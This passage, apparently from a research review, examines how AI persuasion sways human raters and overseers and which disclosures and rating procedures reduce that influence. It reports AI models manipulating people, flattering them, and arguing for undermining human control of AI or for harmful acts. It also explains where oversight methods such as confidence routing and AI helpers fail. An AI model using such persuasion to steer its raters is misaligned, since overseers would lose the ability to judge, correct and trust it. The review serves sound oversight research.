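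Accuracy can also hide the problem, because it depends on the share of answers that are right. If 90% are right, the same approval rates give an accuracy of 79% for neutral text and 81.5% for persuasive text. Persuasion then seems to help raters, although false approvals have risen from three to five per 100 answers. d′ and c do not depend on the share of right answers, as long as the approval rates for right and wrong answers each stay the same.

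With only 100 judgments of each kind, the fall in d′ in this example could easily be due to chance. A real experiment would need more than 500 independent judgments in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. The formulas assume that raters' impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out, which researchers can check by asking raters how confident they are.

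### Questions without an answer key

Many rating tasks, such as judging which of two replies gives better advice, have no agreed answer. A researcher can still measure the AI's influence by randomising which side it argues for and comparing the verdicts with those of raters who saw no argument. Suppose 60% of unaided raters prefer reply A, and the share rises to 72% when the AI argues for A and falls to 50% when it argues for B. The 22-point gap between the last two figures means that at least 22% of raters would have changed their verdict if the AI had argued for the other side.

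A measure of influence does not show whether raters made errors, because some of the raters who were influenced may have learned something relevant from the argument. To find out whether they responded to the argument's merits or to the skill of the writing, a researcher can vary how well each side argues.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how an advocate's skill influences a judge, using 15 court cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. In each case at least one appeal judge had dissented, which suggests that competent lawyers could reasonably disagree. Stronger and weaker AI advocates argued each side, and other AI models decided the cases. If the verdict tends to go to the stronger advocate, whichever side that advocate is on, skill is influencing it. Suttle and Lillis add that a judge should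 be somewhat open to persuasion, since a judge who never responds to an argument is not giving anyone a fair hearing. Because the judges were models, the experiment's design is more useful for studying human raters than its results are.

A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 500 tasks about where AI research was heading, let them use only papers published before a cut-off date, and checked their answers against later papers. It scored how persuasive a reviewer would find each answer separately from whether its claims were accurate and whether its conclusion matched what happened. Research agents made their evidence easier to trace than ordinary models did, but their conclusions matched later events only modestly better. Some agents cited relevant evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a reviewer who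 checks only whether the evidence is relevant could approve a poor forecast.

### Confidence, lasting effects and the reward model

Raters are well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. If raters in the invented example reported an average confidence of 80% for both versions, they would be overconfident by 5 points with neutral text and by 12.5 points with persuasive text. Researchers should also compare confidence in correct and mistaken verdicts, because an average can look reasonable even if raters are equally sure of both. Confidence in mistaken verdicts matters because an overseer who is wrong but confident probably won't ask a colleague, as an unsure one might.

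Researchers can measure how long the influence lasts by contacting participants again weeks or months later, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. This is useful for studying overseers who may act later on something they read today. For contractors, it is more relevant to test whether a persuasive answer affects how they judge the next one. Researchers could have everyone rate the same neutral answers at the end of the session and see whether those who had read persuasive text earlier were more lenient.

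To find out whether the influence reaches the trained model, a researcher can train one reward model on judgments of neutral text and another on judgments that include persuasive text. Both reward models then score new pairs of texts that give the same answer, one with a persuasive argument and one without. If the second reward model scores the persuasive version of a wrong answer 0.4 points higher than the neutral version, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would choose the persuasive version 60% of the time. The researcher should also measure this difference for right answers, because training is more likely to encourage good explanations if the difference is larger for right answers than for wrong ones. Finally, the researcher can train a model with each reward model and have new raters judge the outputs without knowing which model wrote them.

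### When raters agree because they made the same mistake

Raters who read the same convincing argument may all make the same mistake. This matters because developers often treat agreement among raters as a sign of quality, which makes sense if the raters reach their verdicts independently and so are unlikely to share a mistake.

In the invented example, each rater approves 30% of the wrong answers when the text is neutral. If their mistakes are independent, two raters agree about a wrong answer 58% of the time, and a majority of five approves 16% of the wrong answers. With persuasive text, each rater approves 50% of them. Suppose this is because half of the arguments convince 90% of raters and the other half convince 10%. Two raters now agree 82% of the time, but a majority of five approves half of the wrong answers, about three times as many as before.

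Schroeder and colleagues saw a similar rise in agreement when they showed raters GPT-4's suggested labels, although their task had no reliable answer key. To test whether an argument causes raters to agree, a researcher can show one group the same argument for an answer and show another group different arguments for that answer. If the first group agrees more often than the second, its agreement comes partly from the shared argument.

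Shared influences also make an experiment's sample less informative than it looks. With the overlap in this example, five judgments of each answer provide about as much information about the average approval rate as 1.4 independent judgments would. Adding answers is therefore better than adding raters per answer.

### Ability to persuade and tendency to try

These experiments measure how much a persuasive text affects raters, but not how often a model would write one. Suppose one model's arguments add 20 false approvals for every 100 wrong answers it argues for, but it argues this way for only 5% of its wrong answers. It causes one extra false approval per 100 wrong answers overall. A less skilled model that argues for all its answers, but adds only five false approvals per 100 wrong ones, causes five.

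Akbulut and colleagues measured both the ability and the tendency to manipulate in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as persuading someone to support a policy. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive. An AI judge checked the conversations about policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found them in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not.

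Despite this difference, the two versions did not differ detectably in how much they influenced people on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. Still, the results suggest that counting tactics is a poor way to measure how persuasive a model is.

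Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured only whether models try. Their Attempt to Persuade Evaluation counts any message that appears to aim at shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs or actions, whether or not it works. It has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as violence. The test works as follows:

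1. The researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of a statement.
2. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing.
3. The two exchange messages for three rounds.
4. Another copy of GPT-4o decides whether each of the tested model's messages is an attempt to persuade. A smaller model identifies refusals.

GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 clearly harmful topics, although it refused every time when asked directly for help with the same acts. Most of the tested models also argued for undermining human control. The AI judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 84% of sampled messages, and replacing it with other models changed the results only modestly. But the judge could not reliably grade the strength of an attempt on a 100-point scale, so the evaluation records only whether the model tried to persuade.

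*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for clearly harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. An earlier article from their organisation, FAR.AI, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, had reported large improvements in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also fell from about 90% to 25% when it reasoned more. A result for one version or setting may therefore not hold for another, and all of these models now have successors.

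The evaluation tests whether a model will follow an instruction to persuade, but raters are more likely to meet persuasion that nobody asked for. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for this kind of persuasion in 6,000 simulated everyday conversations. The researchers turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions, and had a model play users with 15 styles of response, such as arguing or venting. Five models answered, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were told to be persuasive in half of the conversations, so only the other half tests unprompted persuasion.

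When the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques. Logical appeals appeared in 69% of the replies and framing in 34%. Framing means presenting information in a way that emphasises one side of it. Of 372 popular human replies on Reddit, 63% contained at least one of the techniques. When the models were told to persuade, the share of their replies that used framing rose by 18 percentage points, and they encouraged users to reflect much less often.

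The figure of nearly 100% is a poor measure of influence because a good explanation usually contains logical reasoning. A measure that flags almost every reply also can't help a developer find the ones that are a problem. Poungpeth and colleagues note that a message containing a technique is not necessarily persuasive. The change under instruction is more informative, because it suggests that heavy framing and little encouragement to reflect may be signs of a model trying to persuade.

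### Why an experiment may mislead

Participants who realise that an experiment tests whether AI can sway them may resist the AI so that they look independent, or go along with it to be helpful. Asking for their opinion before and after a conversation makes the purpose fairly obvious. Researchers can present the study as ordinary rating work, mix the test answers with others, and ask participants at the end what they thought it was about. Paying for correct verdicts gives raters a reason to judge the answer rather than please the researcher.

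Most participants are online workers, who may represent paid raters well but doctors or programmers poorly. Experts know more, but they also judge harder material. A study that gives both groups easy questions could make experts look immune to persuasion because they already know the answers. A fairer comparison would match the difficulty of each group's questions so that both groups, without help, answer the same share correctly.

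AI judges are cheaper than people but can react differently. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, the two differed in how they responded to arguments for right answers. Simulated users may also change how the tested model behaves. Gemini used manipulative tactics more often when Akbulut and colleagues replaced real participants with simulated ones. AI judges are better suited to narrower tasks, such as spotting refusals, where researchers can check their answers against human labels.

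Short tasks leave out much of what happens at work. A contractor who reads one model's answers for months may learn its habits, or come to trust it and check less, and a single session can't measure either change. Results from one country also may not apply in another. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the effects in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. Many rating firms recruit internationally, so a test on American participants may not represent the people who do the work.

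### What developers test

Google DeepMind has published the most detail. It added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. This threshold, which the company calls exploratory, concerns people who misuse a model to manipulate others on a large scale. A separate threshold covers models that could get round basic oversight, but the company defines it by the models' stealth and awareness of their situation and does not mention persuasion.

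Google DeepMind compares models partly by how much they change people's beliefs. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely to attempt manipulation than earlier models, but found no evidence that its attempts were more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of a change in belief roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, and that the test had too few participants to show whether this was chance. The lack of a statistically significant difference therefore doesn't show that the two models are equally persuasive. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that two later models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had not reached any of the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework.

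xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company tests, alongside hacking and help with weapons. Kowal and colleagues describe older tests by OpenAI, in which one model tried to get another to donate money or say a particular word, and people compared arguments written by models and humans.

Google's experiments and these older OpenAI tests measure changes in belief, donations, the use of a chosen word, or argument quality, but not how often a persuasive answer leads a rater to approve a mistake. A developer could measure this during ordinary rating work by inserting answers with known errors, in neutral and persuasive versions, and reporting d′ and c for each version.

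## Does it help to tell people that they face an AI, or what it wants?

Identity disclosure means telling people that a message or conversation partner is an AI. Intent disclosure means telling them what the AI has been instructed to persuade them of, and how. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires only identity disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots have had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) points out that such a notice does not reveal whose interests the chatbot serves.

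### Labels that name the AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to read an argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and didn't mention an author to the rest.

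The arguments raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no label and 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label. Both estimates have a margin of error of just under two points, so the AI label could have had a small effect but not a large one. The AI label also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was, and judging accuracy is closer to a rater's job than deciding whether to support a policy.

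Hovland and Weiss found a much larger effect of the source, but they compared a trusted source with a distrusted one. Gallegos and colleagues described both the AI and the human author as experts, so their labels did not vary the claimed expertise. The arguments also relied on evidence and expert opinion, which Gallegos and colleagues think readers may find credible whoever wrote the argument. Older readers were an exception, as arguments labelled as AI-written persuaded them about three points less than those labelled as human-written.

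Studies of conversations have had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites an experiment on conspiracy theories by Boissin and colleagues (2025), in which an AI was about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people were easier to persuade when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote every reply, including those that supposedly came from another participant. People argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position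 was fixed in advance, so participants may have seen little point in arguing.

The researchers randomised what people believed about their partner but not how much they argued, so arguing less may not be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that people are more receptive to an opposing view when told that it comes from an AI. Tormala and Lu found this in research summarised by Stanford University (2025). Their participants considered an AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person.

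*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports, by contrast, that people in its debates who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns labels at random, because people may begin to suspect an AI after finding its arguments unconvincing. But an AI label could plausibly make some people more trusting and others more wary, which would leave the average response almost unchanged.

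### Showing people the instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both kinds of disclosure in one experiment, in the week before Article 50 took effect. They asked 1,500 British adults for their opinion on one of 60 policies, had them chat with a persuasive chatbot for two to six rounds, and then asked again. They ran the chatbot on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep its goal to itself. These instructions had been the most effective in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

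One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third group saw the same badge on a longer card, which began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the main part of its instructions, and warned that the chatbot would not admit to persuading. This group's banner repeated that the chatbot was instructed to change the reader's opinion. The chatbot had no information about which group it was talking to.

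| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position | People who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The label made almost no difference, but the fuller disclosure cut the persuasive effect by about half. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, the researchers estimated the reduction at 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

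Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the label had little or no effect, because failing to detect an effect would not have shown this. Before collecting data, they decided to treat the label and no label as practically equivalent if the difference was smaller than 3.7 points in either direction. The test rules out both a reduction and an increase of 3.7 points or more if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3.7 and +3.7. The adjusted difference was 0.06 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 2.1, which met the criterion for equivalence. The label could still have changed persuasion by a point or two.

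The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In the group that saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. In the group that saw the label, 97.8% recalled it correctly, so they had not overlooked it.

The fuller disclosure seems to have made people think harder. People who saw it reported more counterarguing, felt more manipulated and rated the chatbot as colder than those who saw only the label, but they were not detectably angrier. They also stayed in the conversation slightly longer than people who saw no disclosure. These results fit better with Wood and Quinn's view that warnings work by prompting people to argue back than with the idea that people simply get angry at being pushed. They don't prove that view, because people answered the questions about arguing and anger after the final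 opinion question.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note several limits to their study. The disclosure combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal the aim, so nobody can tell which part caused the effect. They tested one model with one set of instructions, and they chose policies on which people had been easy to persuade. In a real campaign, people might close the chat as soon as they read the disclosure. The effect may also fade as people get used to disclosures, and an operator could lie about the chatbot's purpose.

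Some of the 6.8 points may also come from people who had read the card and wanted to look independent. The rise in open disagreement during the chats doesn't rule this out.

### An interest that people knew about

A similar warning did not help in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues. Participants first decided how much to invest in an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers of the same fund, one charging 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

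Which provider is better depends only on the amount invested. An investor who puts in 45 units each time has 43 left after the first provider's purchase fee and keeps 91% of the final value of those 43, which is the same as investing 39.1 units with no fees. With the second provider, the equivalent is 37.8 units. For 100 units, the equivalents are 89.2 with the first provider and 91.2 with the second. The break-even point is just below 67 units. Market returns affect both funds equally, so one provider is always worse for a given investor, whatever their risk tolerance.

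Investors could ask a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini for advice. The researchers secretly told it to favour one provider, chosen at random. They presented it to some investors as a neutral adviser and to others as their bank's chatbot. Investors in the second group knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but they did not know which provider would earn the bank that bonus.

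| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human with a disclosed bonus | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better provider. The chatbot therefore greatly helped or harmed people's choices depending on its instructions, and telling them about the bank's interest did not detectably change either effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, disclosure raised correct choices by 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. Disclosure may have a modest benefit, but not one close to undoing the 29-point drop the chatbot caused.

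The researchers ran the groups on different days instead of assigning people to them all at once, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Adjusting for age, financial literacy and other characteristics did not change the conclusion. The human advisers had less influence than the chatbot, but their bonuses were always disclosed, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure works better against human advisers than against a chatbot.

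Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, gave people more specific information and still found no clear effect. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When a chatbot tried to sell these books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. In another group, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled each of them "Sponsored", but 55.5% still chose one.

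The 5.7-point drop could be due to chance, but the true reduction could also be as large as about twelve points. Many people did not seem to connect the labels with the chatbot's behaviour. People who had seen the labels scored 35% on average for how accurately they identified the promoted books afterwards, compared with 18% for those who had not. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought of sponsorship as a form of bias in the chatbot.

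### A warning that the model is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warned people about the model's political leanings without describing any instructions it had been given. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds over three rounds.

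Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A stronger warning added the possible politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one. The stronger warning thus cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the milder one cut it by 23%.

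Both versions reduced persuasion significantly more than a general note that AI models have biases which their developers try to correct. People who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more and, as in the British experiment, did not withdraw from the conversation.

### Why some disclosures worked

| Experiment | What the disclosure told people | Influence without it | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
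| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's position, method and instructions | 13.1-point shift (scale of 0 to 100) | 6.3-point shift |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | That the model leaned towards the party they opposed | 1.20-point shift (scale of 0 to 4) | 0.86-point shift |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the chatbot would promote | 61.2% chose a promoted book | 55.5% did |
| Greubel and colleagues | That a bank would profit, but not from which choice | 65.6% chose the worse provider when the chatbot promoted it | 64.8% did |

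None of these experiments tested why disclosure works in one setting and not in another, so the following explanations are only possibilities.

People may need to know the direction of an AI's bias to correct for it. The British participants read exactly what the chatbot would argue for. The investors knew that the bank had an interest but had to guess which provider served it. A suspicious investor could have inferred that the chatbot was recommending whatever paid the bank, but its explanation of the fees may have sounded reasonable enough to prevent this. The weak effect of the general note about bias fits this idea. The result for sponsored books does not, because most people chose a promoted book even though every one was labeled.

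For disclosure to help, people may also need a good alternative to the AI's advice. Someone who distrusts an argument about a policy can keep the opinion they started with, but an investor who distrusts the chatbot still has to pick a provider, and more than a third of investors chose the worse one when they had no advice. The students in Cain's coin-jar experiment also lacked a good alternative, because the biased advice was still the best information they had.

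It may have been reasonable to ignore the label on the books, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and they were on average as good as the others. A reader who likes the sound of a sponsored novel has no strong reason to reject it, whereas an investor who picks the worse provider certainly loses money.

Finally, some disclosures gave people more new information than others. Most people already expect banks to make a profit and shops to promote products. Reading a chatbot's secret instructions, including an order to hide its purpose, is more surprising. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make a similar argument from earlier research on sponsored posts, in which disclosure added little when the intent to persuade was already obvious.

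Repeating the investment experiment with a fuller disclosure would separate some of these explanations. If investors read that the chatbot had instructions to recommend a particular provider and still followed its advice, then the original disclosure's main flaw could not be that it left out which way the chatbot would steer them.

### What warnings do to correct advice

The warning about political bias made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief, even though the chatbot was right. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely gave up their belief, either by no longer agreeing with it at all or by switching to the economists' view. With the stronger warning, 22.1% did, or about twelve fewer people in every hundred.

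The British disclosure may have had a similar drawback. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so people who resisted it were mostly resisting true statements. Their resistance doesn't count as an error, because the policies had no correct answer and a selection of true facts can still be one-sided.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried education instead of a warning. In their 15-minute exercise, LLMimic, people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and then choose between two acceptable replies to earn a higher score from a reward model. The exercise also shows them how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

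The 274 participants then each talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money from them for no particular cause, and the third recommended a hotel. People who had done the exercise had 42% lower odds of paying or choosing the promoted hotel. If half of the comparison group had been persuaded, that would mean about 37% of those who did the exercise were. The true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%, and the payments were simulated, so the result is only moderately good evidence that the exercise works.

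Persuasion fell in the charity and hotel tasks as well as with the chatbot that was trying to extract money. Fan and colleagues accept that the exercise may build general resistance rather than an ability to tell good requests from bad ones. They see some encouragement in the hotel task, where trained participants rated the chatbot as more truthful than untrained participants did. But people can rate a chatbot as truthful without knowing when to follow it, and the experiment was too small to show whether the exercise affected some kinds of request more than others. Participants' scores for AI literacy and trust in AI did not explain the fall in persuasion.

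General resistance can make a rater less accurate. In the invented example, raters approved 85% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones when both were persuasively argued. A warning might make them stricter but no better at telling right from wrong, so that they approve 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy without the warning | Accuracy with the warning |
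|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 70% |

The warning prevents 20 false approvals for every 100 wrong answers, but it also leads people to reject 15 more of every 100 right answers. The warning is worthwhile if wrong answers are common or especially dangerous. When nine answers in ten are right, it causes far more mistakes than it prevents. A developer might still use it in a safety test, where missing one serious fault could matter more than several false alarms.

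An ideal disclosure would make people reject bad advice without rejecting good advice. The investment experiment is the only one of these that could show whether a disclosure does this, because it had a correct answer and a chatbot that argued for it half the time. Disclosing the bank's interest neither reduced the harm from bad advice nor weakened the effect of good advice.

### What a developer could tell a rater

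Raters already know that an AI wrote the answers, so telling them adds nothing. The British participants who saw no label were in nearly the same position. Schroeder and colleagues also found that it made little difference to tell annotators that the labels suggested to them came from an AI.

Tomaino's finding may still matter for overseers who can question a model. A programmer who thinks arguing with an AI is pointless might raise fewer objections to its code than to a colleague's. But nobody in those experiments was reviewing work, and a programmer who has to approve the code has a reason to object even if the AI's position never changes.

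Instructions are the easiest thing to disclose. A developer that has told a model to defend a particular answer in a safety test can show the tester that instruction. This is the situation closest to the one in which disclosure halved persuasion. But showing the instruction would spoil a test of whether the tester can spot a misleading answer unaided.

Most answers that raters see come from models that were not told to persuade. An honest disclosure for these answers would say that the developer had asked for accurate and helpful answers, which could reassure raters when they should be wary. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, a rater who read the models' instructions would have found nothing to worry about.

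The developer could instead describe the training, for example by telling raters that the model was rewarded for answers people approved of. This is accurate, but when both answers come from the same model, the warning applies equally to each and gives the rater no reason to prefer one. It could help only by prompting the rater to check more. When the answers come from different models, describing each model's training could bias the comparison, which is why experimenters usually hide which model wrote which answer.

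A description of a known weakness would be more useful. For example, if a notice says that a model often invents quotations in answers about long documents, raters know to check the quotations. Like the disclosures that worked, this notice gives raters a direction, and they can still accept an answer whose quotations turn out to be real. No experiment described here tested this kind of notice.

A developer may not know what tendencies its model has learned. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy, and standard tests often missed the habits that Williams and Carroll's models had learned. Raters who are fooled by such a habit will not report it, so the developer needs another way to detect it before it can warn anyone.

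A developer that finds a weakness in a model can try to train it away, which would help more than warning users about it. Disclosure is therefore most useful to people who have to use the model as it is. For example, a lawyer who is told that a chatbot invents court cases can look up every case it cites.

Raters would also see any notice under worse conditions than the participants in these experiments did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed their card for at least ten seconds, and each person then discussed a single policy without a strict deadline. A contractor might see the same notice above hundreds of answers a week. If the disclosure worked because it led people to argue back, raters would need time to do so, and a tight deadline may stop a warning from working, much as distraction did in the experiments Wood and Quinn reviewed.

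## Which rating procedures reduce the influence?

Instead of only warning raters to resist the AI's influence, a developer can change the task so that they see less of the AI's argument, see it later, or read a reply to it. Many of these procedures use a second AI to help the rater. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect AI to become harder for people to supervise as its abilities move beyond theirs, so they plan to have AI do part of the supervising. But a second AI that argues for its own verdict can also mislead the rater, so the developer has to decide how much of its work to show.

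### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

Jain and colleagues tested this decision. Trained fact-checkers determined whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users was accurate. The researchers then built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict.

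They divided online raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. The table shows how accurate three of the groups were on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about.

| What raters saw from the AI | When its verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
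| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with its reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures.) When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose about 15 points when the AI was right and fell about 16 when it was wrong, which is over-reliance. When they saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose eight points when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong. Only this kind of help significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences.

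Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without any reasoning, even though every version of the display carried warnings that the information could be misleading. A bonus for accuracy, worth as much as the hourly pay, did not reduce over-reliance either.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found useful evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion. Raters who see only the evidence have to draw their own conclusions, and some will draw better ones than the AI did. But the AI still chose which quotations they saw. The AI in this experiment was meant to be accurate, so the experiment can't show how raters would fare with one that picked true quotations to support a false verdict.

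All the forms of help also made raters slower, and raters who saw only search results took the longest, perhaps because they had the most to read before deciding.

### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

The 280 sentences came from a rule for dividing the work. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people. The AI alone judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, and this combination judged 89.3% correctly.

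The gain is small because people decided only 14.6% of the sentences. Unaided majorities beat the AI by 10.8 percentage points on those sentences, which raises overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (14.6% of 10.8). When people saw the search results and quotations, majorities judged 84.5% of the uncertain sentences correctly, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

Both combined figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same sentences to choose the cut-off and to measure accuracy. Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may also have come from practice, because anyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join the one with evidence.

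A later round of experiments supports that suspicion. By then the raters had done a good deal of fact-checking, and those working without help were right about 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference to combined accuracy, which was 90.5% with it and 90.3% without it. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%. Practice may explain the better scores, but less able raters may also have dropped out. Either way, a developer that tests a helper on new raters can't assume it will still help them months later.

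Routing by confidence limits persuasion because people don't see most of the AI's answers, but it works only as well as the AI's confidence predicts which answers are correct. At the accuracies above, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone, and no person reviewed them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's view

Raters who commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research, including work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which found that having people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. The usual explanation is that people often follow advice to save effort, and deciding first makes them do some of the thinking themselves.

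An initial decision should help less when the rater has little basis for it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Before talking to a chatbot, everyone recorded how likely they thought each answer was. Their first answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The probability they gave the chatbot's preferred answer rose from about 53% before the conversation to about 81% afterwards. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the chatbot alone.

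The experiment shows that people who record an initial judgment can still defer heavily to an AI, and that they may do slightly worse than if they had copied its answers. It can't show whether judging first made any difference, because everyone did so.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Duolingo, the language-learning company, in which annotators labelled short sentences in 11 languages before anyone considered a model's labels. They judged what each sentence revealed about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was a parent or a vegetarian. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues chose this order partly because of Schroeder and colleagues' findings on suggested labels.

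The researchers didn't compare this order with any other. GPT-4o had also influenced the work earlier, by helping to draw up the guidelines that the annotators followed. Even an annotator who never sees a model's label can apply a rule that the model suggested.

The procedure requires an extra judgment per item, but a developer who keeps both judgments can compare them to see how far the AI moved each rater, and can train on the first judgment alone.

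Judging first protects raters only from a second opinion, however. Someone rating an answer has to read it, including any persuasive argument it contains. To judge before reading the argument, the rater would have to answer the question unaided, as Recchia's participants did, and many raters couldn't.

### Letting opposing AIs argue

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposing answers while a person decides between them. They hoped each AI would expose the other's false claims, making honesty the best way to win. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

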